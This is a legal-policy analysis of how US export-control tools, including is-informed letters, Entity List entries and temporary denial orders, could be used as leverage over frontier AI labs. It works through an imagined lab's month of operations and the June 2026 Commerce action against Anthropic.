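# Temporary denial orders and export penalties as leverage over US AI companies

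## Export privileges and how an AI company depends on them

The US Commerce Department controls the export of civilian goods, software and technical knowledge, and it can bar a company that breaks its rules from exporting at all. A company that trains an AI model on its own computers in Texas sends nothing out of the country, and export law gives the department no clear authority to switch those computers off. But frontier labs, which train the most capable models, also sell to foreign customers, run their models in foreign data centres and employ foreign engineers. A lab might agree to stop a training run rather than lose all of that at once. Commerce has apparently never tried this on a frontier lab, so it is unclear whether the threat would work or whether a court would let it stand.

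The answer matters to people who want AI development slowed because using this power would require no new law from Congress. It also matters to people who fear arbitrary state power. After Commerce acted against one lab in June 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) quoted a critic who warned that officials could now do "major damage" to any lab's business "at the drop of the hat".

### BIS and its rules

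*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three federal departments divide control of exports and foreign dealings. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, and the State Department licenses arms sales. Commerce handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which it administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The best-known part of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, which lists items that BIS restricts for stated reasons.

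The rules reach far beyond that list. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or is of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made goods are also covered, generally those in which controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the value (10 per cent for a few embargoed or terrorism-listed destinations) and certain goods that foreign factories make using American technology. Both the chips and the office chairs in a Texas data centre are therefore subject to the EAR. The main exception is software and information that a company has published. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. If a lab posts its weights for anyone to download, they probably fall outside the rules.

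An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and BIS warns against confusing the two. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless the rules require one. Whether they do depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and for what use, and sometimes on the exporter's own conduct. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Control List are called EAR99, and companies can normally send them to most countries without a licence.

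A company's "export privileges" are mostly a general freedom to take part in exports, subject to licence requirements in some cases, rather than a certificate listing what it may export. A denial order removes that freedom. Under BIS's *Part 764*, the chapter on enforcement, such an order can cover any item subject to the EAR, from office chairs to chips. The company also cannot use licence exceptions, the standing permissions that normally let exporters ship without applying for a licence.

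### What counts as an export

BIS distinguishes four ways an item can reach a foreign country or a foreign person: export, reexport, in-country transfer and deemed export. Commerce has applied all four to an AI model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted a letter in which the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" one of its Claude models to approved recipients, including deemed exports.

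An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A lab in San Francisco that copies its weights to a server in Norway has exported them, even if it owns the server. In a reexport, an item subject to the EAR moves between two foreign countries, as when the lab's Norwegian subsidiary sends the weights on to Japan. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If the subsidiary gives its copy to a bank in Oslo, that is an in-country transfer even though the weights never leave Norway.

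A company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. So when an Indian engineer on a work visa reads an AI lab's training code in San Francisco, the lab has exported that code to India. Conversation and visual inspection count as releases, as does handing over a file, provided that they reveal the technology or source code itself. Someone who causes a release by sharing a password needs the same permission as someone who sends the file. Sharing object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export.

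### A month at an imaginary lab

Suppose a frontier lab named Larkfield has its offices in San Francisco, a training cluster in Texas, rented space in a Norwegian data centre and customers on several continents.

In the first week of the month, Larkfield starts a training run in Texas. American staff launch it, the chips stay where they are, and the new weights are saved to a disk in the same building. Although everything in that building is subject to the EAR, Larkfield needs no licence because it has exported nothing.

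In the second week a German insurer signs up and starts sending prompts to a Larkfield model that runs in Texas. Prompts and answers cross the Atlantic, but the weights stay in Texas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a good case that Larkfield has not exported anything. The insurer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and in a 2016 rule it took the position that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers, so that access comes to resemble a slow transfer of the model itself. The essay responds that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, with effort, and BIS still leaves object code out of its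 definition of a deemed export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised the narrower possibility that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making a controlled item.

Commerce took the broad view of what counts as an export in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign nationals to use two Anthropic models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department reversed it on 30 June. For ordinary question-and-answer use, the narrow reading looks stronger. If foreign subscriptions are not exports, BIS will find them harder to take away, and export law will provide less leverage.

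One rule could apply to Larkfield's sales even if no item is exported. Under BIS's general prohibitions, US persons, including companies, need a licence to perform services that they know will support military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. If the insurer were a front for such a user and Larkfield knew it, the argument about prompts would hardly matter.

In the third week Larkfield copies its weights to Norway so that European customers get faster answers. This is clearly an export, but it is less clear whether it needs a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for the weights of certain advanced models, and Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Yet BIS's online copy of the EAR still included a provision on model weights in August 2026. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist,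 told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the Trump administration is not enforcing the earlier controls on models. Larkfield can probably send the weights without a licence, though a cautious lawyer would want written confirmation. Larkfield also ships two racks of AI chips to the same hall. The law on chips is more settled because, as Cremean notes, existing AI controls fall mainly on hardware. Advanced chips are on the Control List, so Larkfield has to check whether sending them to Norway requires a licence.

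In the fourth week, two engineers join the training team in San Francisco on work visas, one a citizen of India and the other of China. When they read the source code, Larkfield makes a deemed export to each country. On the Harvard Law Review essay's reading, giving them access to the weights is probably another release of technology. Larkfield will usually need no licence for these releases as long as the code and weights are EAR99. If BIS listed them, Larkfield would have to determine separately whether it needed a licence for India and for China. Export law would then affect the training run in Texas because of the citizenship of the engineers working on it.

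Larkfield may have applied for only one licence during the month, for the chips, or for none, but it has used its export privileges almost every day. The harm from losing them would depend partly on how much revenue it lost. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that sales abroad are a major source of the revenue high-tech companies use to develop their next products. He was warning against excessive controls, but an official seeking leverage could take the same point as a reason to expect pressure to work, since a lab pays for its next training run partly with what it earns from the last one.

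### Six instruments

The Commerce Department can interfere with a month like this in several ways, which differ considerably in who must comply and how much warning it gives.

| Instrument | Effect | Who is bound | How fast | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement in the general rules | Exporters must apply before stated exports | Everyone who deals in the item | When the rule takes effect, sometimes at once | Yes |
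| Is-informed letter | One company must apply before stated exports | The recipient | At once | No |
| Entity List entry | Suppliers must apply before sending items to the listed party | Everyone who would supply that party | After a committee vote | Yes |
| Temporary denial order | Export privileges end for up to 180 days, renewable | The named company and everyone who deals with it | At once, with no prior hearing | Yes |
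| Ordinary denial order | Export privileges end for the period in the order | The named company and everyone who deals with it | After a decided case, a settlement or a criminal conviction | Yes |
| Fine | The company pays | The company | After a settlement or a decided case | Usually |

A general rule can take effect quickly. BIS's rule on the foreign affiliates of restricted companies took effect on 29 September 2025, a day before it appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The bureau later suspended the rule for a year.

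An is-informed letter is quicker and less public. BIS (2024) guidance to industry describes it as notice to a single company or university that it now needs a licence for specified items, destinations or activities. A recipient that ignores the letter violates the EAR, just as if it had ignored a published rule. Under some provisions, an official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and does not publish them. The June 2026 action against Anthropic took this form. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that it had gone through no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. The R Street Institute's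 *The Fable Fiasco* objected that a control with a real basis in national security should apply consistently across the industry. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a control does so when it is imposed by private letter to one company.

The Entity List is the best known of the six because of the Chinese companies on it, but it is the least useful against Larkfield. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets BIS list parties for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, but expressly forbids using that provision to list a US person, which includes a company incorporated in the United States. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, according to a BIS notice in the Federal Register. An entry can require a licence even for EAR99 goods.

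Denial orders have no such limit. Under the three kinds of licence requirement above them in the table, a company can apply for a licence and carry on if BIS grants it. After a denial order, the company may not even apply unless BIS makes an exception. BIS publishes every denial order in the Federal Register because customers, shippers, banks and suppliers must also obey it, and some of the dealings it forbids them take place wholly inside the United States. BIS can extend an order to related companies, so Larkfield could not simply move its exports to a sister firm. BIS can also write a narrower order than the standard one, which gives an official some choice over how much of Larkfield's business to interrupt.

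A fine costs a company money but lets it keep operating. An ordinary denial order can do far more damage, but BIS normally has to win a case or reach a settlement first, and by then a training run may have finished. A temporary denial order is as broad as an ordinary one and can be issued almost as quickly as a letter. eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, lets a single Commerce official, the assistant secretary, sign one without hearing from the company, but only to prevent an imminent violation of export law. The training run in Texas is not such a violation, so anyone who wanted to stop it this way would have to base the order on Larkfield's other activities that month, involving the prompts, the copy in Norway, the chips or the engineers.

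## Finding an export violation by an AI company

BIS can fine a company or take away its export privileges only if it can point to an export violation or, for a temporary denial order, to one that is about to happen. Usually it must show both that the company exported something and that it lacked a required licence. Much of what a frontier lab does meets only one of these conditions. When Larkfield, the imaginary lab, copies its weights to Norway, it exports them, but in December 2026 it would not normally need a licence. When it answers prompts from a Chinese company on the Entity List, it is dealing with a customer subject to licence requirements, but it may not be exporting anything.

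### Chips and servers

Shipping a rack of servers abroad is clearly an export, and the rules on advanced chips are detailed enough that a company could break them by accident. BIS last changed them on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need licences to send advanced chips to China and other countries that BIS groups together as security concerns, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert the chips. Norway is not among these countries, so Larkfield can probably ship its two racks there without a licence. Larkfield might not need a licence even for Malaysia, because the rule exempts qualifying end users with American headquarters as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Failing to report it would be a violation,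 but weak grounds for a denial order.

BIS has loosened the rules elsewhere. In July 2026 it gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips, according to the Federal Register. Since January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed exporters to seek licences for certain chips bound for China. The conditions include a cap on volume and a requirement that the Chinese recipient screen remote users. An exporter that lied about meeting either condition would risk penalties, but this risk applies much more to chip makers than to labs.

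Under another, less obvious part of the November rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain customers. These customers are businesses that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers changes of use. If Larkfield owned a large hall in Norway and began renting spare capacity to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, chips that had arrived lawfully would now need a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

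An official looking for a serious violation could reasonably start here, because the item is physical, the export is undisputed and BIS cares about the customer. But a lab can avoid the problem by turning those customers away. If Larkfield only rents computing capacity from a company that imported the chips itself, that company is the more likely violator.

### Model weights in a foreign data centre

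Export control is mostly about movement. Villasenor (2016) explains in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* that whether controlled data on a European server got there unlawfully depends largely on whether it came from the United States. Larkfield's weights came from the United States. Export Law Blog likewise holds that any American company that stores controlled technology on a foreign cloud has exported it.

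The difficulty is showing that the company needed a licence. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Commerce abandoned the rule two days earlier, but the rule's entry for the weights of certain advanced models, 4E091, stayed in the published regulations for another eighteen months, unenforced. The November 2026 rule removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster, and the Control List no longer has an entry for model weights as such.

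An aggressive official might still argue that a lab needed a licence if it sent weights abroad during those eighteen months, while 4E091 remained in the regulations. The lab would reply that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, and that companies are entitled to rely on their regulator's statements. The official's argument could not support a temporary denial order in any case, because a company cannot be about to violate an entry that no longer exists.

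A better case would depend on who receives the copy. Cremean points out that an American item left off the Control List is still subject to controls on particular users and uses. If the Norwegian data centre belonged to a company on the Entity List, or if Larkfield knew that a Chinese military-intelligence agency would run the model there, Larkfield could need a licence for weights that it may otherwise send without one. A commercial data centre with European customers gives an official neither of these grounds for a case.

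Publishing the weights would put Larkfield further beyond BIS's reach, since the EAR generally do not cover published software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Perversely, BIS may have fewer violations to find at a lab that gives its model to everyone, including users in China, than at one that keeps a single guarded copy in Norway.

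### Foreign engineers

Larkfield makes a deemed export whenever one of its Indian or Chinese engineers reads the source code, but it needs a licence only if sending that code to the engineer's country would require one. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche products, so ordinary training code is unlikely to fall under them.

Giving the engineers access to the weights also raises the question of whether weights are "technology" or software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay tends toward the same view. The old entry's number, 4E091, supports this view, since E is the Control List's code for technology. The opposing argument is that weights resemble object code, because people cannot read them and they are useful only when a computer runs them.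 If that is right, the rule that leaves object code out of deemed exports would protect Larkfield when it shows its weights to foreign staff in San Francisco, but not when it sends the weights abroad. BIS removed some of the best evidence for treating weights as technology when it deleted 4E091.

Under current rules, an official would struggle to find a violation in Larkfield's hiring. But hiring is the only possible source of a violation that involves the training team, so a new licence requirement for deemed exports would affect the training run in Texas more than one for chips or foreign sales.

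### Barred customers

Larkfield clearly commits a violation if it sends chips or weights to a company on the Entity List without the licence its entry requires. But a lab is much more likely to sell such a company a subscription. Entity List requirements apply to exports, reexports and transfers of items, so if answering prompts is none of these, the subscription is not a violation just because the customer is on the list.

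A company can also break the rules through the services it provides. In an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the rules apply to stated facts, BIS (2009) told a cloud computing provider that its service was not itself subject to the EAR. The provider would still need a licence, however, if it knew that the service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A separate rule covers support for military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look at strong evidence.

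BIS would have a strong case if Larkfield's security team flagged an account as probably belonging to a missile institute and the sales team kept it open. BIS would not have to prove that a prompt is an export. Larkfield's best reply would be that it closed the account promptly, or that it had no particular reason for suspicion. BIS also said in 2009 that the provider did not have to ask its users' nationality. A careful lab would therefore seldom commit this violation. However, a lab that monitors its users closely will acquire more of the knowledge that can make it liable.

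Ownership complicates customer screening. BIS's 2025 affiliates rule extended some restrictions to companies owned by parties on its lists. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that rule on hold until 9 November 2026, or later if the bureau extended the suspension. Whenever the rule is in force, Larkfield has to know who owns its customers before it sends them any chips or weights.

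### Prompts and answers over the internet

Most of a lab's foreign customers only send prompts and read the answers. If that counts as an export, BIS has a great many potential violations to pursue. The main obstacle to counting it as one is BIS's own past statements.

In its 2009 opinion, BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not exporting, because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The company would be exporting only if it also sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions. In January 2011, BIS did not require deemed-export licences for a provider's foreign IT administrators who maintained its cloud systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). That decision is little help for Larkfield's engineers, because they work on the lab's own code rather than on machines that hold customers' data.

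The 2014 opinion is closer to the case of an AI model. A company asked about online shops where customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software had been exported, even when the customer was a foreign government and the application was a restricted type of encryption software. A model that runs in Texas and answers questions from a German insurer looks very much like that application. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied widely on all three opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

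Commerce has some room to argue that AI is different. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the opinions covered a limited range of situations, and BIS itself cautioned in 2009 that other facts might lead to other obligations. The company that asked for the 2009 opinion let customers run their own programs and could not see what they ran, whereas an AI lab supplies the model that composes the answer. The 2014 opinion also includes a reservation that "there may be export of technology" even when no software moves. Some lawyers have always seen the distinction between using a program remotely and downloading it as artificial. In response to the 2014 opinion, Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the foreign user works with the software in the same way in both cases.

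#### Release, object code and publication

The legal test depends on where the user is. For a foreigner inside the United States, Commerce must show that Larkfield released technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and a chat window does not give the user even a brief look. For a user in Berlin, Commerce must show that Larkfield sent something controlled out of the country. The object-code exclusion does not help Larkfield there, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Larkfield would instead argue that it sent no code at all.

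Larkfield might also argue that a model open to any paying subscriber counts as published. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. It seems weaker than the other defences because the public can use the model but cannot obtain a copy, and the lab takes great care to prevent anyone from getting one. The exception for published information suits individual answers better. If a model repeats what anyone can find in a published handbook, Larkfield has a good argument that the EAR do not cover the information.

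#### Distillation

Commerce's best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer of the model is distillation, in which a lab extracts a model's capabilities by questioning it systematically. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this to its models.

The argument also has a problem with scale, because the German insurer's few thousand prompts would not reproduce a frontier model. At most, distillation would justify treating a huge, systematic campaign of queries as a release, and in such a campaign the lab is normally the victim. Members of Congress have treated these campaigns as a kind of theft. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October 2026 proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help companies counter them. It would be odd for BIS to penalise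 a lab for being the victim of such a campaign, unless the lab knew what was happening and kept accepting payment.

#### Answers as technology

Under the theory that a single answer can be controlled technology, an export violation would not depend on whether the model has moved. ECRA defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein gives the example of information for equipment and software used in cyberattacks. The answer crosses the border and the user reads it, and the reservation in the 2014 opinion leaves room to treat that as an export.

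The theory would be hard to apply, because an official would have to find a particular answer, identify the controlled item that it helps someone make or use, check that the information was not already public, and confirm that a licence was required for the user's country. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR use the word "required" where the statute uses "necessary". BIS defines "required" strictly, to cover only the information peculiarly responsible for the features that made BIS control the item, so general help with programming would not qualify.

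Still, this may be the most promising theory for finding a violation based on prompts. A large lab sends so many answers abroad that its logs may well contain a few that meet every condition. Such a violation would justify demanding that Larkfield improve its filters, and perhaps fining it, but it would be a much weaker reason to treat every foreign subscription as an unlicensed export.

#### What Congress and BIS have done since

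Congress has considered giving BIS the power that it may lack. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Remote access means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS could require a licence for such access and penalise companies that provided it without one. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracker. Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, another tracker, shows no later step, and as of December 2026 the Senate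 has apparently not voted on it.

Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach remote access. The bill is decent evidence of what legislators believed, though Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt. The sponsors of another bill, the Cloud Security Act, made a similar assumption in June 2026. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes one of them complaining that adversaries rent the computing power they are not allowed to buy.

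BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. In November 2026, five months after Commerce had treated access to Anthropic's models as an export, BIS issued a rule expressly about remote access. If BIS had settled on that view, the rule was an obvious place to state it. Instead, BIS required a licence for the chips that provide the access. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The rule covers rented computing power rather than AI models, so it does not settle the question. But it leaves the three opinions in place, and under the present rules Larkfield has the stronger argument about ordinary prompts.

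### Creating a violation with a letter

If Commerce finds no violation of the existing rules, it can use an is-informed letter to impose a new requirement on one company and wait for the company to break it. Suppose that on Sunday Larkfield can lawfully copy the weights of its newest model to Norway. On Monday the department tells Larkfield that it now needs a licence to export the model or release it to any foreign person. If an automatic update sends a new version to Norway on Tuesday, Larkfield has violated the EAR. If BIS learned on Monday evening that Larkfield intended to let the update run, it could argue that a violation was imminent.

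Commerce took the first of these steps against Anthropic in June 2026. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered sending the two models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes and could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

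Anthropic complied, which gave Commerce no obvious violation and so no ground for a denial order. The two-step route works only if the company defies the letter or makes a mistake. A lab with foreign staff, foreign servers and automatic updates has many ways to release a model accidentally, but one that switches everything off at once, as Anthropic did, has few chances to do so.

A deeper weakness is that a letter can require a licence for exports but cannot change what counts as an export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which customers' software sends prompts to a model.) If he is right, Anthropic could have kept answering foreign prompts without violating anything. But it would have had to decide within ninety minutes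 whether to risk its export privileges on that reading.

The letter has a stronger legal basis where the export is clear, as when weights are sent abroad or source code is shown to foreign staff. The two-step route is therefore more useful against training than any of the ordinary rules. A letter about a model still in training would make it risky for Larkfield to let its Indian and Chinese engineers handle the weights, even inside the building in Texas. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the other model. Rozenshtein warned that keeping such staff away from the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Keeping them away would also slow a training run, perhaps badly, though Larkfield could continue with citizens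 and permanent residents.

Commerce withdrew the June requirements at the end of that month. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick said that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks that the models "now presented". An official would need to send a new letter to use the same route again.

### The legal bases of the June 2026 letter

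Lutnick relied on two provisions with different weaknesses: a section of ECRA about emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and a section of the EAR about military intelligence, 15 CFR 744.22(b).

The emerging-technology provision lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model that is good at finding security flaws in software seems to fit that description. The word "interim" suggests that Congress wanted Commerce to be able to act before finishing a full set of rules. Cremean argues that legislators wrote ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

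But the government can control a technology on this basis only after identifying it as emerging. Cremean lists the factors the statute sets for that decision, including whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they said ECRA requires, and if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

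Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he explained that is-informed letters in general do not go through the same review as licence applications. That may well be correct about such letters, but it does not explain how two commercial models came to count as emerging technology, which is what the members wanted to know.

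The military-intelligence provision avoids this problem because it lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the Control List, if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use it for, or divert it to, military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this fear as his reason. Mayer Brown thinks that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding some factual basis. The worldwide scope may also be defensible, because diversion can begin anywhere, and a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada as easily as through one in Hong Kong.

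Lutnick stretched the provision, which concerns particular users in particular countries, by applying it to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. Mayer Brown calls a requirement of that scope unprecedented. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Rozenshtein finds the framework plausible but argues that Commerce could justify banning all foreign access only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. Anthropic said that the weakness a tester had found was narrow and that rival models could find the same flaws.

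The House members also asked for the evidence behind the finding of risk, the technical evaluations and the names of those who prepared them. They asked whether unrestricted models from other companies had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler told the July hearing that another part of Commerce assesses models, and he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Commerce's case would be much stronger if the center had found that these two models posed a danger that others did not, but singling out Anthropic would be hard to explain if it had found similar abilities across the industry.

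Commerce might hope that each provision makes up for what the other lacks, since one is not limited to particular foreign users and the other does not require a finding that the technology is emerging. A critic would reply that the department must fully satisfy at least one of them. A tidier alternative, which Mayer Brown suggests, is for BIS to identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the Control List. Every developer would then know where the threshold lay, but anyone who wanted to pressure a single lab would lose the advantage of a private letter.

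Both provisions are about technology reaching dangerous people abroad. An official who wrote to Larkfield to try to stop its next training run would have to justify the letter by the risk that the model would leave American control. Larkfield could weaken that justification by offering to keep the weights in Texas and restrict who can access them.

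## Issuing and renewing a temporary denial order

To get a temporary denial order, investigators in BIS's Office of Export Enforcement write up their evidence and ask the bureau's Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement to sign the order. They do not need to tell the company or have the agreement of a judge or another department. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, they must show that the public interest requires an order to stop an "imminent violation" of ECRA, the EAR, or a BIS order or licence. The rule does not specify how much evidence this takes.

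The assistant secretary must define the imminent violation in the order and explain why the company got no hearing, leaving out anything too sensitive to publish. In practice, the explanation can be minimal. The body of a February 2025 BIS order against a Florida freight forwarder gave no separate reason for skipping a hearing. Prosecutors had charged the firm's president more than nine months earlier, so the order is very unlikely to have depended on surprise.

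### What "imminent" means

A violation can be imminent because it is about to happen, as when Larkfield, the imaginary lab, plans to send weights to Norway the next day without the required licence. The rule also lets BIS call a violation imminent because it is likely, even if nobody knows when it will occur.

To argue that a violation is likely, BIS usually relies on what the company has already done. It can show that the conduct under investigation was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again, rather than technical or negligent". It should also show that other companies need a warning to stop dealing with the suspect in US-origin items. BIS would have a weak case if Larkfield forgot to report a chip shipment, or if an old script copied a file to the wrong server and staff stopped it the same day. Read literally, however, "and/or" allows BIS to rely on conduct that a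 company repeats openly.

The Florida order, published in the Federal Register, shows how BIS can argue that future violations are likely. It named Apelsin Logistics, its president Kirill Gordei and five foreign companies. According to BIS, an associate of a Moscow company gave Gordei false invoices in August 2023 for a mass spectrometer bought in California, and told him the instrument needed a licence for Russia. Gordei allegedly had it sent to Moscow through Turkey anyway. Over the next nine months, federal officers stopped three more shipments, including engine parts, tractor parts and a fire-detection harness for aircraft. BIS counted eight exports or attempted exports in all, worth about $1.2 million.

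Officers had stopped the last of those shipments in May 2024, more than eight months before BIS issued the order, and BIS did not identify any particular shipment still to come. BIS argued that Gordei, who was awaiting trial, and his firm had hidden their part in the trade so deliberately that they were likely to continue despite his arrest. That inference is fair for someone who forges invoices, but it would be much weaker for a company whose past "violation" came from an honest disagreement about what the law requires.

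### Duration, publication and related companies

The order can last up to 180 days. BIS now normally makes it effective when it is signed, delivers a copy to the company and publishes it. The Apelsin order appeared in the Federal Register five days after the acting assistant secretary signed it, so some of a company's suppliers and customers may learn of an order only after it takes effect.

BIS can extend an order to "related persons", meaning people or firms linked to the company by ownership, control, affiliation, a position of responsibility or some other business connection. It must first give them notice and a chance to comment. Larkfield's Norwegian subsidiary would clearly qualify, and its chief executive probably would too. A close commercial partner, such as a cloud company that resells Larkfield's models, might also qualify through its business connection, though BIS would have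 to explain why including the partner was necessary to prevent evasion.

A related person can appeal the finding that it is related, but it cannot contest the underlying order or oppose its renewal. The Norwegian subsidiary would therefore have to rely on Larkfield to do both. If BIS accuses the subsidiary itself of a likely violation, BIS can name it as a full respondent, which gives the subsidiary the right to object.

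### Renewal

A temporary denial order expires unless BIS renews it. When a Belgian businessman appealed in 2026 against an order from 2022, BIS dismissed the appeal as moot because it had let the order expire after 180 days, according to the Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026).

To renew an order, BIS must file a written request at least 20 days before the order expires, giving its reasons and anything that has changed. Except in unusual circumstances, it must deliver the request to the company. The company can oppose renewal in writing until seven days before expiry, or five days before if it has a good excuse. It is entitled to a hearing if it asks for one in that submission. But the assistant secretary who decides whether to renew also holds the hearing, which is ordinarily just oral argument. The company normally cannot demand evidence from BIS, though the assistant secretary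 may allow a limited request for documents. If nobody objects in time, the assistant secretary can renew the order without a hearing.

The only issue at renewal is whether BIS should continue the order to prevent an imminent violation. Larkfield's refusal to pause its training run in Texas would not be a proper ground for renewal, and proof that the order was ruining its business would not by itself defeat a renewal.

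Suppose Larkfield receives an is-informed letter in early 2027, believes BIS had no power to send it, and carries on as before. The timeline would be roughly as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | BIS tells Larkfield that it needs a licence to export the weights of its newest model |
| 2 February | BIS learns that Larkfield will let an automatic update send the weights to Norway on 4 February |
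| 3 February | Investigators request a temporary denial order; the assistant secretary signs it, with immediate effect |
| About 8 February | The order appears in the Federal Register |
| 13 July | Last day for BIS to request renewal |
| 26 July | Last day for Larkfield to oppose renewal and ask for a hearing |
| 2 August | The order expires unless the assistant secretary has renewed it |
| 29 January 2028 | A 180-day renewal granted on 2 August expires |
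| Start of August 2028 | A one-year renewal granted on 2 August expires |

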